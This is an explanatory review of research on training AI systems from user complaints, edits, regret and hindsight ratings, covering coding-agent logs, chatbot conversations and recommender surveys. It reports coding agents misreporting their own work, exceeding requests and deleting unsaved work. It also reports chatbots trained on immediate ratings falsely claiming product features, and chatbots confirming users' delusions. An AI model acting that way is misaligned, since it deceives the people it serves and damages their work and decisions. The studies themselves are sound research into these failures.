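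Their method uses the fact that a language model can usually work out what such a complaint is about. It goes back to the original request, shows the model the complaint as a message from the future, and calculates how probable each word of the original response has become. For the $i$-th word $y_i$, the learning signal is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

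where $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before the word. If the complaint makes a word less probable, $A_i$ is negative, and training makes the model less likely to write it in future.

With made-up numbers, the probability of "YES" might rise from 0.70 to 0.75 once the model has seen the complaint, giving a signal of 0.07. The probability of continuing with a comma might fall from 0.60 to 0.02, giving a signal of −3.4. The model learns that the answer was fine but that it should have stopped there, which it couldn't have learned from an overall thumbs-down.

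Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, which gave about 50,000 pairs of a response and the user's next message. They used one set of conversations that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback and another chosen at random.

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general chat) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
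| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they came from ordinary conversations without ratings or edited responses. Copying ChatGPT's responses doesn't explain the gains, because when the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate those responses, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

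The method also adapted quickly to individual users, played by language models. With a user who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preferences. This adaptability makes the method easy to misuse, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't distinguish a reasonable complaint from an attempt to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

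They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole response equals the user's reward for it, apart from a correction term. In practice, the size of the signal depends on how the model interprets the complaint. In the example, −3.4 means that the model now treats the comma as almost certainly wrong, but the user may have been only slightly annoyed, so a large signal doesn't imply strong dislike.

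The method also depends on recognising which messages are complaints. In the researchers' examples, a request for an email followed by "What is 27*4?" produced almost no signal, as it should. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that complaints are harder to recognise in real conversations. The study tested whether a computer could detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message, using 824 messages from 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them.

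About 18% of the messages followed a response that had dissatisfied the user. On a measure where guessing scores 18% and perfect detection scores 100%, the best detector reached 33%. A similar detector that read only ChatGPT's response, and not the user's message, reached 32%. Some people were dissatisfied without showing it. Other people changed the subject for reasons unrelated to the response, and detectors sometimes mistook this for annoyance. The dataset was small, but users labelled their own reactions, which is a rare advantage.

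### How developers correct coding agents

Programmers who work with coding agents leave unusually detailed records, because the logs contain their messages and the project's history shows which code they kept. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns.

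Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved versions of their projects. Developers discarded about 30%, far more than they rewrote by hand. A discarded block of code, like an emergency stop, doesn't show why the developer objected.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions, including an earlier part of the SWE-chat collection. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer's pushback revealed a problem. An episode could belong to more than one category.

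| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran commands incorrectly | 3% |

These complaints are good evidence of what developers want agents to avoid, including things that tests of the finished code would miss. For example, the code may work even though the agent turned a small database change into a full migration.

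How often developers complain about a problem is a poor guide to how serious it is. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. In 11 episodes, or 0.07%, the damage was hard to undo, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. A learner that counted complaints would give these cases almost no weight, though most developers would put up with a lot of ordinary annoyance to avoid losing their work.

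Severity was also hard to judge from the logs. Two human annotators agreed on it in 71% of a sample of episodes, and the language model that labelled the full dataset matched their agreed answer in only 64%. Tang and colleagues studied only what developers asked for and intended, leaving out preferences and values because they thought chat logs couldn't provide reliable evidence of them.

Even finding the complaints required judgement. A language model first proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second check removed nearly half. One common error was to label behaviour inappropriate when the developer hadn't objected to it. A system trained on those labels would learn the labelling model's values as if they were the developer's.

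### Silent users and unnoticed faults

All of these methods learn from people who respond. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how often users don't respond. They used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it marked 62,557 as having gone wrong in some way. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

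They call the most common pattern the *walkaway*, in which the conversation ends abruptly after a failure. In a *silent mismatch*, the chatbot answers a slightly different question and nobody points it out. In a *confidence trap*, it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, unaware that there is anything to complain about. People who walk away, by contrast, may know exactly what was wrong.

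The 79% figure probably overstates how often users keep quiet about something they dislike. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so no later message could contain a complaint. Among longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. The labels are also a language model's judgements, and some users who left may have had what they needed.

Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. No user was there to react to the new answers, so this last result was almost inevitable and doesn't show how often people complain about current models.

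Missing complaints matter more because people miss or ignore some kinds of fault more often than others. Suppose a user minds a wrong figure ten times as much as a stiff sentence, and 100 drafts contain one of each. The user notices every stiff sentence but only ten of the wrong figures, and fixes whatever they notice. The records will contain 100 edits for tone and ten for accuracy. A learner that treats frequency as importance will conclude that the user cares more about tone, and collecting more drafts won't correct the error.

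The coding records contain a likely case of this. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code with sessions in which developers and agents shared the work. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in the first kind and 56% in the second. But an automatic checker found that code from the first kind introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. The tasks may have differed, but a higher share of accepted code is weak evidence that the code was good, and Baumann and colleagues warn that it may reflect less scrutiny.

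Some objections also never reach the logs because users find it easier to act on them than to describe them. Tang and colleagues expect that their data under-represents small coding errors, because developers often fix these in their editor without telling the agent. A developer who abandons a session may leave no record at all. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if they had missed another 20% of sessions and all of those had failed, the average success rating would drop from 73 to 59 out of 100. A user who realizes months later that they regret following a chatbot's advice is unlikely to return to the conversation to say so.

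The people in the records are a selected group too. Both coding studies rely on developers who chose to publish their sessions, which favours early adopters and leaves out most private projects. Someone working on a hospital's software may have much stronger views than these developers about what an agent must never touch.

### When circumstances change

Finally, people also edit good drafts. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an invitation to a meeting on Tuesday, and it writes a good one. The meeting room then becomes unavailable, so the user changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday". All three ways of learning from edits would treat "Tuesday" as a mistake in the draft.

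*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions. Its labelling instructions define pushback as a message that corrects, rejects, interrupts or redirects the agent because of what it did, and exclude messages that add information the agent could not have had. By this rule, "I told you Wednesday" counts as pushback, but "the meeting has moved to Wednesday" does not.

The rule is harder to apply to an edit, because the changed word looks the same in both cases. A learner could check whether the original request mentioned Wednesday, but the reason for a change is often in a phone call or another document. It could also ask, "Was this wrong when I wrote it, or has something changed?" Asking would interrupt the user, so it makes most sense for changes that could matter a lot, even small ones such as a new dose or an inserted "not".

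## Regret in surveys and chat records

Suppose a chatbot user asks for help with a message to an ex-partner, likes the draft and clicks the thumbs-up. They send it, the ex-partner blocks them, and by evening they wish they had written it themselves. Unless someone asks them again later, the thumbs-up is the only judgement on record. Edits and complaints have the same weakness, because people usually make them before they have seen the consequences.

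### Users who regretted a chatbot's help

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for later judgements in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. They wanted to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, since any of these can lead people to do things they later regret. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

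| What the chatbot could distort | What a severe case looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral questions to it entirely | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of their life | 1 in 6,000 |

A small language model first filtered out conversations with negligible risk, such as requests for coding help. A larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test, because a model could rate every moderate case as severe and still pass. The rates are therefore rough. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

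A severe rating means only that the conversation could have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Transcripts seldom show what a user values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore searched the moderate and severe cases for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying they regretted following the advice. They found signs of distorted actions in about 270 conversations (0.018% of all conversations) and of distorted beliefs in about 720 (0.048%). They found no signs of distorted value judgements.

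The regretted actions were typically messages. Users sent partners or relatives something that Claude had drafted, then made remarks like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". (These phrases come from summaries written by a language model, which illustrated what users said without quoting them exactly.)

A learner can get more information from remarks like these than from a thumbs-down. "It wasn't me" suggests that the user minds sending words that don't sound like their own. A system could take this into account the next time someone asks for a love letter. But many of the messages had led to arguments or rejection, so outcome bias may explain some of the regret.

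The true number of regretted actions is probably higher than 270, because Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

### How ratings differed once users had acted

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a different sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the thumbs-up rate in several groups with the rate in the whole sample.

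| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user's value judgements or actions had been distorted | Below average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |

The first row points to a risk in training chatbots on immediate ratings. People seem to like it when a chatbot agrees with them or tells them exactly what to say, even when this may not be good for them. Nobody offered them a more careful answer, though, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have disliked one.

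The drop in the second row is weaker evidence that people change their minds, because it comes from comparing different conversations and doesn't show the same users liking an answer and later regretting it. The drop is also partly a result of the method, since the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify distorted actions, and a user who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up.

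Users who had adopted false beliefs were an exception. Some believed in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still believed what the chatbot had confirmed, and such conversations kept their high ratings. People can't regret a mistake until they discover it. Someone who sends a clumsy message may get an angry reply within minutes, but someone who believes their colleagues are spying on them may treat whatever happens next as further proof. A learner that treated the absence of regret as approval would score this person's conversation as helpful.

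Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers had learned users' apparent preference for risky ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected responses supported users in giving up their own judgement about as often as randomly picked ones did, so selecting with the reward model made little difference to the problem.

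### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

People who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will work out. A chatbot can influence that prediction, for example by exaggerating how good a product is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows raters the likely consequences of the advice before they rate it.

The method rests on a distinction between two values, which in condensed notation are

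$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

$s$ is the true state of the world, such as which features a television has, and $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user in that state. The *foresight value* averages $U(s)$ over $b$, what the user believes after talking to the chatbot. The *hindsight value* averages it over $P$, the beliefs of a simulator that hasn't read the conversation. A lie can raise the foresight value by changing $b$, but the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better choice, because nothing it says changes $P$.

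In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three for sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two did, while one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and buying nothing as 0. If the product has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

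| What the chatbot says | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the televisions have 8K | Buys the cheaper of the two | 1 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight favours the lie by one point, and training on hindsight favours the truth by one point.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model played both the user and the simulator. In one shopping test, training on immediate ratings brought average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true score of customers' choices fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41, but the true score was 0.18.

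Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret.

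| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The same people gave both ratings, so this is much better evidence of a change of mind than the thumbs data. The two chatbots got almost the same immediate ratings, even though one led most of its buyers to a product they didn't want to keep.

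The study is weaker evidence of how much people mind being misled. As in the robot experiments, the experimenters set the participants' goals, and returns were free. Charging participants different fees for returns would better show how much they minded.

People who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. A system trained on such ratings could become too cautious, because users would discover its bad recommendations but not the good ones it failed to make.

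### When the simulated consequences are wrong

In the study with people, buyers learned the true outcome, but during training the language model playing the user received only the simulator's prediction. If that prediction is wrong, even an honest rating is based on an outcome that wouldn't happen.

The television example shows how large an error has to be before it matters. Suppose the simulator gives a probability $p$ that the television has 8K, although it doesn't. The hindsight value of the chatbot's false claim is then

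$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

The claim scores −0.8 if $p$ is 0.1, so training still discourages it, but it scores 0.8 if $p$ is 0.9, and training then rewards the chatbot for making it. The simulator can therefore be somewhat wrong without doing harm, but the chatbot learns to give bad advice once $p$ passes one half.

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is safer than an immediate rating because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by misleading the user. This is a real advantage, but the chatbot can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly rates as good.

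They also tested a less accurate simulator, the small model that was being trained. The true score was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings. This is encouraging, but the simulation was easy, since it mainly involved reporting whether a product met a requirement. Simulating how an ex-partner will react to a message would be much harder.

A simulation can also be accurate but incomplete. In another of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that only a \$950 model had them, but a \$770 model did too. The customer bought the \$950 model. This version of the training simulated hindsight only about the product the customer bought, which did have adjustable racks, so a rater would have had no reason to object. The customer would regret overpaying by \$180 only if they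 saw the other price.

Stopping the simulation too early has a similar effect. A simulation of a loan that ends after a month shows the money arriving but hardly any of the repayments. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation is accurate for $N$ steps, cutting it off there changes the measured difference between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

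Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the error could be as large as 3.1 points after 10 steps, but only 0.05 after 50.

Raters can miss rare harms even when the simulator is perfect. If a piece of medical advice causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, a rater who sees 20 simulated patients has a 98% chance of seeing no reactions. They will probably approve of the advice, even if they would give up a great deal to avoid the reaction. Designers could show raters the worst plausible outcomes along with their probabilities, but they would have to know what those outcomes are.

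### What surveys of recommender systems ask

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products people see. They learn mainly from *engagement*, such as clicks and watch time, so a video that someone finished in disgust can count as a success. Surveys can help correct this, but most measure dissatisfaction rather than regret.

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) was an early project that asked people explicitly about regret. Its 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report videos they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports, 71% of them about videos that YouTube had recommended.

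Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people could report any kind of bad experience. A report could mean that the volunteer found a video upsetting, thought it was a waste of an evening, or thought nobody should see it. Volunteers reported videos from the video's page, so many were probably reacting to what they had just seen rather than looking back on a choice.

The reports still contain information that a written rule would leave out. Research assistants checked about a third of them against YouTube's own guidelines, and Mozilla estimated from this that only 12% of the reported videos should have been removed or not recommended. The volunteers had apparently regretted watching many videos that the guidelines allowed.

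Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

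Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted. But Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet only once, as people read it. This measures a stated preference, but someone could say yes to an angry tweet and wish a day later that they hadn't read it.

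They also simulated a feed of the tweets each person said they wanted most. This feed was less angry and contained less hostility towards the reader's own political side, but about as much towards the other side. People seem to have objected mostly to attacks on their own side, since a general objection to political hostility should have reduced both kinds.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what young Americans clicked on with what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources, but hadn't engaged with those sources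 any more than with unreliable ones.

The final sample contained only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded four others for showing no gap between their clicks and their coins. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is, nor was it designed to. Its interviews explored how people explain the gap. One participant had once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received many similar posts. This is close to regret, although the study mainly compares a quick reaction with a considered wish.

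Coins are a good way to measure how much people want something, because giving more to one post means giving less to another. They are much worse for measuring how much people dislike something, because nobody can give a negative number of coins. A participant who is bored by a post and one who finds it repulsive will both give it zero. Letting people spend coins to keep a kind of post out of their feed would distinguish boredom from repulsion.

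Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, came closer to asking about regret. They surveyed 6,644 people, and then another 3,864, about everyday situations such as speeding through a video they turned out not to want. They call it *tolerance* when someone keeps engaging with a recommendation after realising that it doesn't interest them. Respondents linked tolerance to wasted time and frustration.

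These answers look back on a general kind of experience rather than a particular recommendation. To find individual cases, Zou and colleagues looked for behaviour such as clicking on a product without buying it. When they stopped treating such behaviour on a large video platform as ordinary interest, the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. A higher return rate is useful to a company, though people can also return out of habit.

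### Who doesn't answer

Meta explained in January 2026 that it uses survey answers to rank videos on Facebook Reels. It interrupts randomly chosen viewing sessions to ask viewers, on a scale from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A model learns to predict the answers, and Facebook promotes videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules predicted would match someone's interests, 48.3% did, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. This is strong evidence that surveys can improve a system at scale. But viewers answer immediately after watching, and people can regret watching a video even if it matches their interests. Meta also reduces the five possible answers to two before training, which discards most of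 the information about how much someone disliked a video.

Choosing sessions at random avoids a problem with Mozilla's data, where people chose whether to take part. Only about 4% of Mozilla's volunteers sent a report, and someone who installs an extension to expose bad recommendations may notice more of them than most viewers do. Mozilla acknowledges both biases. Milli and colleagues recruited paid participants, but their sample was still younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

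Even with random sampling, many people ignore the question. Meta corrects for this by giving some answers more weight. Suppose half of a video's viewers use the app heavily and half use it lightly. The video suits 60% of the heavy users and 30% of the light users, so it suits 45% of viewers overall. If 8% of heavy users answer the survey but only 2% of light users do, the video will suit 54% of those who answer. Counting each light user's answer four times brings the figure back to 45%.

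Giving more weight to light users' survey answers works only if the light users who answer resemble those who don't. If the ones who hate a video close the app before the question appears, the weights only amplify the opinions of those who stayed. Someone who regrets the hours they spent on an app may have deleted it, so a survey inside the app won't reach them.

Selection can also change over time. In the thumbs data from Claude, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose during 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Users may have started to confide in the chatbot more. But fewer people may also report basic errors as models improve, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings even if nothing else had changed.

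A better survey of regret would choose past conversations or recommendations at random and contact the people involved days or months later, including those who had stopped using the service. It would ask whether they would make a particular choice again and what they would give up to undo it. Asking more than once would help, since what people regret changes over time. Researchers would also need to check some of the outcomes themselves, because a person who still believes a conspiracy theory that a chatbot confirmed would honestly report no regret.
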